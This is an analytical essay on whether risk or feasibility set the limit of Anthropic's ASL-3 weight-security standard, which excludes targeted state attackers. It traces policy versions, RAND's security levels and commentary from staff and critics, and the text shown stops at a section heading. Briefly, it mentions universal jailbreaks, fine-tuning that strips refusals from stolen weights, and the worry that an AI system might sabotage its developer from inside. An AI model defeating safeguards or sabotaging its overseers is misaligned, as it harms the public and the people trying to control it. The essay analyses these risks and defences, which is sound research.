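# Did risk analysis or feasibility set the non-state limit of AI weight security?

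## Which attackers the standard leaves out, and two explanations for it

The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard is a set of requirements for protecting AI models against theft. It is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ties the strength of its safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help people with modest scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force at the time.

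The standard covers thieves such as criminal gangs, terrorist organizations and corporate spies, but leaves out government operations that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's published reason is based on risk, namely that attackers this capable would gain little from the model. A competing explanation is that no AI company could keep such attackers out at a price it would accept, so Anthropic set the limit where it could expect its defenses to hold.

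### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, studied how to protect them, and its cost figures show why they are worth stealing. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the model's structure before training, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and possibly deducible from them.

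Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once someone steals the weights. Anthropic runs separate AI classifiers alongside Claude Opus 4 that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of content about weapons. It also monitors traffic and repairs its defenses when someone finds a way around them. These safeguards all depend on the model running where Anthropic can monitor it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief could run the model on outside hardware and so get the long, uninterrupted access that most worried the company's biosecurity advisers, because making a weapon takes many steps and repeated advice. The model is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, but a little further training can probably remove them. A company also can't recall a copied file the way it can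 close an abuser's account. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### From capability threshold to security standard

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic tested its stronger models against a list of capability thresholds. Each threshold required safeguards, which could include a deployment standard (against misuse of the running model) and a security standard (against theft). If Anthropic could not show that a model was well short of a threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed, apply the higher standard, and check that the model did not need an even higher one. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 under this rule, without having determined that the model needed the protections.

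Anthropic promised that if it failed to meet a required standard, it would find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also not train models of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, likewise describes a commitment in the original policy to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

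The main trigger for ASL-3 is a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or use these weapons. This help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's or group's ability to do harm that comes from access to a model. Uplift depends on who is using the model and what they could have done without it, so the same model may give a chemistry student a great deal of uplift and an established weapons laboratory none. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full use of the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money, up to a year, and no specialist expertise at the start.

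A model reaches the CBRN-4 threshold if it gives substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programs that already have expert teams. Anthropic's working definition was a model that lets people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The company expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, but had not yet published their details.

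The ASL-3 Security Standard also applied to models that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning they could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, marked a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. So the policy did provide for defense against states, but for more capable models.

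### The scope clause of May 2025

The standard's scope clause covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider or devising a new attack chain (the steps that take an intruder from first entry to the weights). It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains around zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about).

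An intelligence service can therefore be in or out of scope, depending on how it attacks. Anthropic has committed to stopping one that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not one that studies Anthropic's systems for a year and writes a new exploit for them.

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm." The follow-up assessment was meant to test this forecast by requiring Anthropic to show that a model under ASL-3 remained far enough below the higher thresholds, including CBRN-4. The forecast covers only harm that the excluded groups would do themselves. It does not address second-hand spread, in which weights stolen by a state reach other groups through a leak, sale, gift or further theft. Those groups might be the novices for whom Anthropic set CBRN-3.

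A footnote limited the standard's coverage of employees to "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from staff without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded staff who have such access or can request it, and anyone working for a foreign state. Anthropic gave a different argument for this exclusion. It wrote that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than from theft. The few employees able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. At AI R&D-4 the company feared sabotage by the AI system from inside, which does not require theft. If the danger lies in mass access, theft by outsiders such as a criminal gang, which the standard does cover, also matters mostly when the thieves pass the weights on.

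The clause is no longer in force as written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not contain it, although in it the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

### Where the line falls on RAND's ladder

RAND's study defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, on a scale that no AI company drew up. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. The last column of the table below compares the May 2025 scope clause with these levels.

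| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's examples | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; indiscriminate mass attacks | In scope |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | In scope |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | In scope, except employees with access to weights |
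| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, at a rate of over 100 operations a year | Out of scope if aimed at Anthropic |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state puts first | Out of scope |

Anthropic's line is close to the boundary between RAND's SL3 and SL4. On insiders it falls short of SL3, because RAND makes reducing insider risk a key goal of that level and considers people with authorized access to the weights a critical part of the problem. Anthropic does cover untargeted state campaigns, which is broadly consistent with the SL3/SL4 boundary because RAND classifies operations by the resources behind them, not by who runs them. A government ministry's mass phishing campaign would therefore rank near the bottom of RAND's scale.

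To build this scale, RAND asked experts to score how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. Eight of the methods were probably beyond the three lower classes but within reach of at least one of the two upper ones, so a defender who moves from SL3 to SL4 has to deal with new kinds of attack. RAND put criminals and insiders together at SL3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. This method matters for the dispute because it ranks attackers by how hard they are to stop, without considering what they would gain from a stolen model.

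### Two explanations

According to the risk explanation, Anthropic left states out because stolen weights would add little to the harm they can already do. A government with a serious weapons program employs its own experts and doesn't need a model to substitute for them. On this view, if Anthropic had thought the weights would add much, it would have included states whatever the expense. According to the feasibility explanation, Anthropic left states out because it could not stop them at a cost it would accept, and it would have done so even if the weights would have helped them a great deal.

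A little arithmetic helps to separate the two. For any class of attacker,

expected harm from theft = probability of a successful theft × additional harm that the theft makes possible.

If the risk explanation is right, the second factor is close to zero for states, so there is little point in reducing the first. If the feasibility explanation is right, the second factor may be large or unknown, but the company cannot reduce the first, at least not without ruinous delay. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

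Both explanations may be true, since a company can have two reasons for a decision, each sufficient on its own. They can also be hard to distinguish in principle, because whether an increase in harm counts as "meaningful" depends partly on the resources needed to prevent it. A small risk is worth removing if doing so takes few resources. Anthropic did consider practicability. It wrote in the same policy that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development in setting its standards, and that it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." That sentence is about the required safeguards in general and doesn't mention the exclusion of states. The commitment to stop if a standard could not be met is more suggestive, because it gave Anthropic a motive not to require of itself what it could not do, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic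 acted on that motive.

Someone outside the company who accepts the risk explanation can conclude that a theft by a foreign intelligence service, however damaging commercially, would not make a biological attack much more likely, and that nobody else needs to step in. But if feasibility set the limit, a danger remains, and a government relying on the published reason would not know there was a security gap for it to fill.

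Anthropic might have excluded states because it could not stop them, and still have been right that stealing the weights would give them little help in causing harm. Safety today depends on whether that is true. Anthropic's motive matters for what to expect later, when a model does offer states substantial help and the policy's reasoning calls for protection against them.

### How to tell them apart

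If risk set the limit, the standard should leave out attackers with little to gain from the weights, whereas if feasibility set it, the standard should leave out those that are hard to stop. The two criteria give the same answer for most attackers, because a state with first-rate hackers often has first-rate scientists too, but they differ on a few cases in the clause. The clause identifies the ten or so non-state groups by their resources and their skill with zero-days, not by their knowledge of biology. Its division of state programs by technique is even harder to explain by risk, since a state gains the same from the weights whether it stole them with a common tool or a new one. Anthropic could fairly reply that defenses against criminals already stop common tools, so covering states that use them takes no extra effort, but that reply makes the effort of defense part of the reason for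 the limit.

Another test is to look at what is recommended by bodies that do not pay for the defenses, such as research institutes and regulators. If states gain little from a model at the CBRN-3 level, these bodies should accept a non-state limit for such a model. If cost set the limit, they should tend to ask for more security. The recommendations compared must be for models of similar capability. RAND's security levels alone cannot provide this comparison, because RAND stated that they do not imply how much security any given model needs. Who pays may also bias both sides, leading these bodies to ask for too much security and companies to ask for too little.

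The line may also move over time. If risk analysis set it, it should move with test results. States would come into scope once Anthropic could no longer show that a model gives them little uplift, and the company would wait if its defenses were not ready. If feasibility set the line, it should move with engineering. States would come into scope once the company had learned how to stop them, and if a model reached the threshold before then, the threshold or the requirement would probably change instead. A change made when both conditions are met is evidence for neither explanation. The explanations can be told apart when a model may well help states but the company cannot yet keep them out.

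## What successive versions of Anthropic's policy say

Anthropic published nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It added a scope clause that excludes states in the second version, thirteen months after the first, and removed the clause in February 2026. The texts show which reasons Anthropic gave and when, though not what the drafters thought privately. A reader can therefore check whether the requirements changed when Anthropic's stated view of the danger did.

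### 2023: theft should be expensive for a state

The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) committed the company to some protection against states. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would harden its security so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and advanced attackers such as states could not do so "without significant expense." Anthropic never put a figure on the expense, so no auditor could have determined whether it had met the goal, but the policy still required it to address the threat from states.

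In this version, the intended protection against states increased with the safety level. ASL-3 was supposed to make theft expensive for states. ASL-4, which Anthropic only sketched, was supposed to make it "prohibitively costly," even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself.

The 2023 text gives some support to both explanations. Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first. In a footnote to that forecast, it set aside states and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing until higher safety levels. The footnote belongs to the definition of a dangerous model, not to the security requirements, so the exclusion began as a judgment about whose destructive power a model would increase. This is probably the strongest evidence for the risk explanation in the policy's history, because Anthropic wrote the footnote long before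 any of its models needed ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic also considered practical difficulty. It predicted that ASL-4 security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies of the day and would take new research and several years of planning. It also developed its ASL-3 controls in consultation with RAND researchers whose study, then unpublished, ranks attackers by how hard they are to stop.

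### October 2024: the scope clause

In version 2.0, Anthropic (2024) dropped the goal of making theft expensive for states and introduced the scope clause. It excluded states that target the company, because further testing "should confirm" that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

Anthropic also changed how it described the ten or so non-state groups. In 2023 it identified them by their resources alone, but the later version added that they could build new attack chains around zero-days. A group's ability to hack Anthropic doesn't directly affect how much help it needs with a pathogen, so this edit moved the basis for the exclusion away from uplift and toward the difficulty of defense. Anthropic may have made the edit only because it was moving the exclusion into a standard about theft, and people who write such standards normally describe attackers by their hacking ability.

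Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope." That description fits the ten groups, which the 2023 text had also excluded, better than it fits states, because the company gave up an earlier goal for them. The practical loss was probably small, since controls that stop criminals also make theft harder for a government. But Anthropic no longer had to show anything about states when it assessed its own security.

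Anthropic had also not yet set a pass mark for the promised testing. It planned to confirm that a model would not help states by comparing it with the capability thresholds for ASL-4, which it was still defining in October 2024. For five months the exclusion depended on a test that nobody could have run, so the company had excluded states based on a forecast. This did no harm at the time, because all of Anthropic's models were then under the lower ASL-2 standard.

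Other parts of the same revision suggest that Anthropic did use risk to decide which attacks to cover. It removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers, and explained that these models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.

The revision that stopped requiring protection against targeted state attacks also introduced the sentence calling the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment". Anthropic had a further reason to avoid requirements that few could meet, because it hoped other companies would copy the policy and added that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt the safeguards. This is evidence that feasibility helped determine what went into the policy. It is weak evidence about states in particular, because "sufficient investment and advance planning" could also describe the years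 of work that Anthropic had expected ASL-4 to take.

Version 2.0 was stricter on AI research than its successors. It had a single threshold, which a model reached if it could either do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model that reached the threshold required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic wrote that it expected to require protection against state-level theft as well, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration."

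### March 2025: a test for states, and a later start for protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) supplied the missing test by adding CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programs. The forecast in the scope clause could then be proved wrong, as a policy based on risk should allow.

The same revision split the AI research threshold in two. The ability to do a junior researcher's job became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic no longer said it expected to need more. Protection against states now began at AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 (4.2 from more computing × 2.8 from better algorithms × 3 from improvements made after training). A model would reach AI R&D-5 if it led to two years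 of such growth in one, or roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

Anthropic called these changes minor updates that clarified the thresholds. The word "especially" in version 2.0 suggests that Anthropic had always worried more about acceleration than about automated junior staff. But the earlier expectation covered both cases, and Anthropic gave no reason for dropping it for one of them.

### May 2025: employees with access to the weights

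Anthropic made its last change to the standard on May 14, 2025, and activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days later.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk," except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." That exception fits the exclusion of states, because a foreign intelligence service can attack through an engineer who secretly works for it. In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exception to anyone working for a state, however unsophisticated, and to every employee who has or can request access to systems that process weights, regardless of whom they work for.

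Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as an employee with such access, regardless of technical skill. A skilled hacker on the sales team without that access would not qualify.

Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 in its public log of policy updates as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed this in a post on the forum LessWrong shortly after the launch. He wrote that outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access or what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered most ways of working with a model, the exception might apply to a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against criminal gangs without protecting itself against its own employees, since gangs commonly break into an employee's account and use whatever access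 it has. Finally, he objected that Anthropic had lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it.

Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that theft matters little at CBRN-3, but he was more worried about AI research. He thought that a model able to replace junior researchers would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile or less careful developer, and that ASL-3 security would have to suffice for every model from that point up to the much higher ASL-4 thresholds.

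The claim that states gain little from the weights cannot justify the wider exception. An employee might sell the weights to a criminal group, give them to a terrorist organization or post them online out of anger. Any of these could get the weights to people with little training, and Anthropic set CBRN-3 with such people in mind. Anthropic instead argued that a universal jailbreak is the more likely route to mass use and that few employees can steal the weights.

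The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, because a working jailbreak can spread among users within hours and doesn't require expensive hardware. The point about numbers is weaker, because the number of possible thieves is a poor measure of how many people might end up with the model. One employee who publishes the weights can give them to everyone with enough computing power. And if jailbreaks are so much more likely that theft by employees hardly matters, theft by a criminal gang should hardly matter either, yet Anthropic continued to require strong protection against gangs.

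Anthropic had planned controls for these employees. In October 2024 it published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 security, which included removing standing access to the weights. Staff would get temporary access only with a hardware key, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to hire outside testers to simulate insider attacks. Version 2.2 did not cancel these plans, and Anthropic wrote that it would keep strengthening its protections against insiders. But under version 2.2 it no longer had to show that these controls would stop an employee with access to the weights.

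The timing fits the feasibility explanation better. Anthropic had used the same definition of CBRN-3 since October 2024, and the changelog contains no new finding about what employees might do with stolen weights. The difference in May was that the company was about to certify that it met the standard. A more charitable possibility is that Anthropic, as people often do, read the requirement closely only when it had to comply, and then noticed that it was stricter than the danger warranted. In both accounts, the company had little reason to revise the footnote that week apart from the difficulty of complying. The episode is direct evidence only about insiders. For states, it shows that the company was willing to adjust the same standard when meeting it was difficult or inconvenient.

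### Can skill in hacking stand in for skill in weapons?

The scope clause divides states by technique, which the risk explanation doesn't easily account for. The best reply is that skill in hacking indicates skill in weapons development. Anthropic can't inspect a foreign weapons program, but it can learn something from the quality of an intrusion. An intelligence service that devises a new attack chain for a single target probably belongs to a government with money, good universities and patience, and such a government can employ biologists who already know more than they could learn from a CBRN-3 model. A service that relies on mass phishing may belong to a poorer state without such people. On this reading, the clause expresses a judgment about risk in terms that a security team can use.

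The reply works well for the ten or so non-state groups. Anthropic excludes a group only if it can use zero-days and has state-level resources or backing. A rich group without good hackers stays in scope, which is at worst unnecessary caution.

It works less well for states, because the clause excludes any state program that specifically targets Anthropic, whatever the state's resources. One of the clause's examples is recruiting an insider, and bribing or blackmailing an engineer takes money and nerve but no skill in software. A government can also buy an exploit it could not have written. The excluded class therefore includes states with weak science and one well-placed agent.

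Anthropic's own thresholds also reflect differences in what states know about weapons. CBRN-4 concerns programs that already have expert teams, so when Anthropic shows that a model falls short of it, it shows that such a team would get little help. A state with no expert team is closer to the beginners described in CBRN-3. Almost any state can probably afford to hire a few biologists, but then its money explains why it gains little from the model, and its hacking skill adds nothing to that explanation. Anthropic could have drawn the line by resources, as it did for non-state groups in 2023.

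The forecast in the clause also covers more than biology, because it concerns these attackers' ability to do harm in general. Version 2.2 named cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, including discovering zero-day exploits and automating large intrusions. Attackers' hacking skill is a poor reason to expect them to gain little from a model with this capability, since an experienced hacking unit may get more out of it than a novice would. Anthropic promised to keep studying cyber operations but set no threshold for them, so the follow-up assessment had no standard for checking this part of the forecast.

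In three awkward cases, the clause follows how hard an attacker is to stop rather than how much the attacker could expect to gain. It includes a powerful state using common tools and a rich non-state group without good hackers, though both gain little and are easy to stop. It leaves out a poor state with a recruited insider, which may gain a lot and is hard to stop. Security policies have to use rough categories, so a few such cases would not prove much if they did not fit a consistent pattern. Including attackers who are easy to stop is harmless, as Anthropic could point out, so the argument depends mostly on the poor state with an insider, and there are probably few such states.

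### The same line for a model that does research

This reasoning about biologists doesn't apply to AI R&D-4. A model that can do a junior AI researcher's job is useful to anyone with an AI program, and a state with good hackers, many chips and its own engineers may gain the most from stealing it. Anthropic had recognized this danger in 2023, when it suggested that a model might belong in ASL-4 if its weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program." A model that only just reaches AI R&D-4 might not provide a massive boost, but Anthropic required the same non-state standard for every model from there up to AI R&D-5, from one that can replace a junior employee to one that almost doubles the speed of the whole field.

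Anthropic's stated worry at AI R&D-4 is sabotage by the AI system itself, which explains why the company might not require protection against states. But the ASL-3 Security Standard is mainly meant to prevent theft of the weights, so this worry makes it harder to see why Anthropic required the standard at this threshold at all. One possible reason is that controls on employees also restrict an AI system that works through their accounts. Version 2.2 weakened this explanation, since an AI system that does a researcher's job might well need the kind of access that the new footnote put out of scope.

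Anthropic may have needed a security requirement for AI R&D-4 and used the one it already had. This third explanation, convenience, would count against the idea that a separate risk analysis produced the security limit for each threshold. The practical consequences were limited. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. It replaced the threshold two weeks later.

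### February 2026: recommendations and commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrites the policy. Earlier versions required the company to apply particular safeguards on reaching a threshold. Version 3.0 instead has two tracks. One recommends what all leading developers should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and the other states what Anthropic expects to do whatever its competitors decide. The table compares the tracks for the three thresholds at which theft of weights matters.

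| What the model can do | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous through use or theft; precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | The same argument for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers; security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
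| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | The same argument for attackers backed by top-tier states, with security roughly at SL4; controls on insiders, up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research; comprehensive logging of AI development; alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports |

Anthropic says it made the split because of a collective action problem: the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one company stops to build better defenses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It wrote that it would promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic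 (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of the new version that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone.

The first row of the table favors the risk explanation. In the industry column, Anthropic describes what safety would take without promising to do it, so the cost to Anthropic should have had less influence there. Still, for a model that helps people with basic training, it recommends protection only against individuals and small teams. Its language about theft is if anything milder than before, because in 2025 it used the word "opportunistic" for the attackers that the lower ASL-2 standard should stop. If Anthropic had privately believed that states would gain much from such a model and had left them out only because of the expense, it could have included them in this column. It had some reason not to, since a recommendation it did not follow would have been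 embarrassing, but in the next two rows it published recommendations well beyond its own plans.

The case in the second row can separate the two explanations. Anthropic's risk analysis leads it to recommend SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, while its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Something other than risk determines what the company commits to, and Anthropic says it is that a single developer cannot bear the burden alone. In this dispute, that counts as feasibility, because the company would not accept losing ground to competitors.

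The admission concerns more capable models and came sixteen months after Anthropic had excluded states, so it isn't direct evidence of why the scope clause left them out. But it casts doubt on the risk explanation's assumption that Anthropic would have brought states into scope as soon as its tests called for it, whatever the expense. Anthropic's 2025 text suggested it would do so, but by 2026 the company was no longer willing to promise this.

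In the third row, Anthropic no longer treats insiders as a minor matter and recommends that even employees with the most access should be unable to cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with its May 2025 argument that insiders matter less at lower thresholds. The recommended security level fits less well, because Anthropic names attackers backed by top-tier states but suggests roughly SL4, while on RAND's scale only SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Anthropic adds that developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, and that parties bound by the regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. Which states a company must defend against would then depend partly on which had joined such a regime, regardless of what they stood to gain from a theft.

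Competition had gradually gained influence over the policy before this. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out relaxing a model's safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, to avoid a "race to the bottom." A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to act. Version 3.0 was organized around competitors' behavior.

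Some binding commitments remain, but they depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model in the third row, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of the industry recommendations. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which Anthropic thought likely enough to justify rewriting the policy.

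Version 3.0 does make any gap easier to see. Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months that discuss whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommended standard. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks other developers create anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic also promised to try to avoid weakening its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them." A government reading version 3.0 can learn that Anthropic thinks some models call for protection against states and does not promise to provide it, whereas from the scope clause it would have learned only that states had little to gain.

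### Later versions, up to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the two tracks. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

In version 3.3, of May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the policy as it stood in February, a model reached the threshold if it gave significant help to capable attackers. Now the model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic also lowered the harm required, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. The revision therefore made one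 part of the definition harder to meet and another easier. Anthropic said it made the changes to track the danger better.

The threshold also no longer names states. CBRN-4 was about state programs, while the current text covers any team that a real attacker might plausibly assemble. Anthropic still recommends roughly SL4, a level designed against state-sponsored hackers, because a model could help a team that need not belong to a state. Anthropic had assumed in the scope clause that capable hackers have little to gain from the weights, but the current text does not include that assumption.

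Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A speedup from AI tools does not count if the overall pace of progress is still steady or slowing. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize."

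In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached this threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said in a November 10 securities filing that it had based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain.

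Under the policy of May 2025, a very similar finding would have required protection against state-level theft. Under version 3.4, the finding leads to a recommendation of roughly SL4 for the industry, and to the research, logging and reporting in Anthropic's own plan. By April the company had launched the security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. But it had withdrawn the unconditional requirement nine months before it announced that it had reached the threshold, which is the order of events the feasibility explanation predicts. In its argument about competitors, Anthropic gives a reason for the change but does not claim that states had less to gain from the weights than it had thought in 2025.

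Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and the policy has stated this explicitly since version 3.1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on its builders' choices. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), he wrote there that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause could be cited as evidence that risk governs the company's decisions. However, it does more to prevent misuse by customers than to prevent espionage, because a state can steal the weights of a model that Anthropic has trained but not released.

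## What the policy's authors and critics say about how the line was set

Several people at Anthropic have explained the policy's security goals in interviews and forum posts, often more frankly than the company did in the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has explained the most. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to AI companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the same day as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, he wrote that he began advising the company heavily about a year after it adopted the policy. He joined full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0.

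He was closer to some of these decisions than to others. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments, so he did not see first-hand how the company came to exclude states in 2023. Anthropic introduced the scope clause in October 2024, about when he began advising, and he doesn't say in his post whether he helped write it. The policy was his main job when Anthropic revised it in March and May 2025. He speaks for himself, not the company, but he isn't disinterested, since his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders.

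### Before and during the launch of Claude Opus 4

In mid-2024, a few months before Anthropic introduced the scope clause, an interviewer asked Nick Joseph, who works on training models at the company, what it would do if it had to protect a model from the best state hackers and computer security had not advanced far enough. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) excerpts the interview. Joseph replied that security usually reduces productivity and that there would always be some balance between the two. He did not think Anthropic would demand zero risk. He accepted that in an extreme case the company might be unable to train the model at all, and he compared this to the other ways a company can fail.

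Joseph was asked about future models that would need protection from states, so he had no reason to argue that states would gain little, and he did not. His answer shows that at least one person at Anthropic expected the cost of security to influence how much of it the company required.

In May 2025, Perrigo reported in Time magazine (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers. It aimed to have defenses that could deter them by the time it needed ASL-4.

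This admission confirms part of the feasibility explanation. When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic knew it could not stop states. If the standard had covered them, the company would have had to find equally strong interim measures or hold back a new model, at a time when Claude brought in over $2 billion a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company was trying to prepare early because it didn't want its safety measures to affect customers. So Anthropic had a motive to leave states out. But a company that sincerely thought states had little to gain would have been just as vulnerable, because it would not yet have built defenses against them.

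Kaplan also said that the danger that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 was the risk of "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh," who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. This fits the risk explanation, and it carries some weight because Kaplan was a founder of the company speaking at the time of the decision. However, he was explaining why the company had strengthened its protections, not why they did not extend to state attackers.

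### Karnofsky on the lone attacker

In July 2025, two months after the launch, Karnofsky criticized the industry's promises about weight security as too strict. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave them as an example of commitments that companies should not have made. He thought theft was "a very small part" of the danger from a lone bioterrorist, who would have to steal the weights, retrain the model, and then run it without the company's help. He argued that anyone able to do all that has a lot of resources and probably an easier way to get what they want.

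Karnofsky's version of the risk analysis makes excluding states look reasonable, since it implies that even the people Anthropic worried about most would rarely benefit from a theft. But it also makes the rest of the standard harder to explain. If theft adds so little to the danger from lone attackers, a standard based on that danger could have stopped well below organized crime and corporate espionage, rather than between criminals and states, where Anthropic put the line.

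His argument also assumes that the terrorist and the thief are the same person. A criminal group could steal the weights and publish a version with the refusals removed, and the terrorist would then need only the hardware to run it, or access to someone else's. This is a reason to keep criminal groups in scope. Weights could also reach terrorists second-hand from states.

Karnofsky was talking only about biological weapons. In the same interview he argued that automated AI research is the main worry, but he did not say how well a model that can do it should be protected against states. The interview therefore does little to explain why Anthropic used the same non-state standard for AI R&D-4.

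### The dispute over cloud providers

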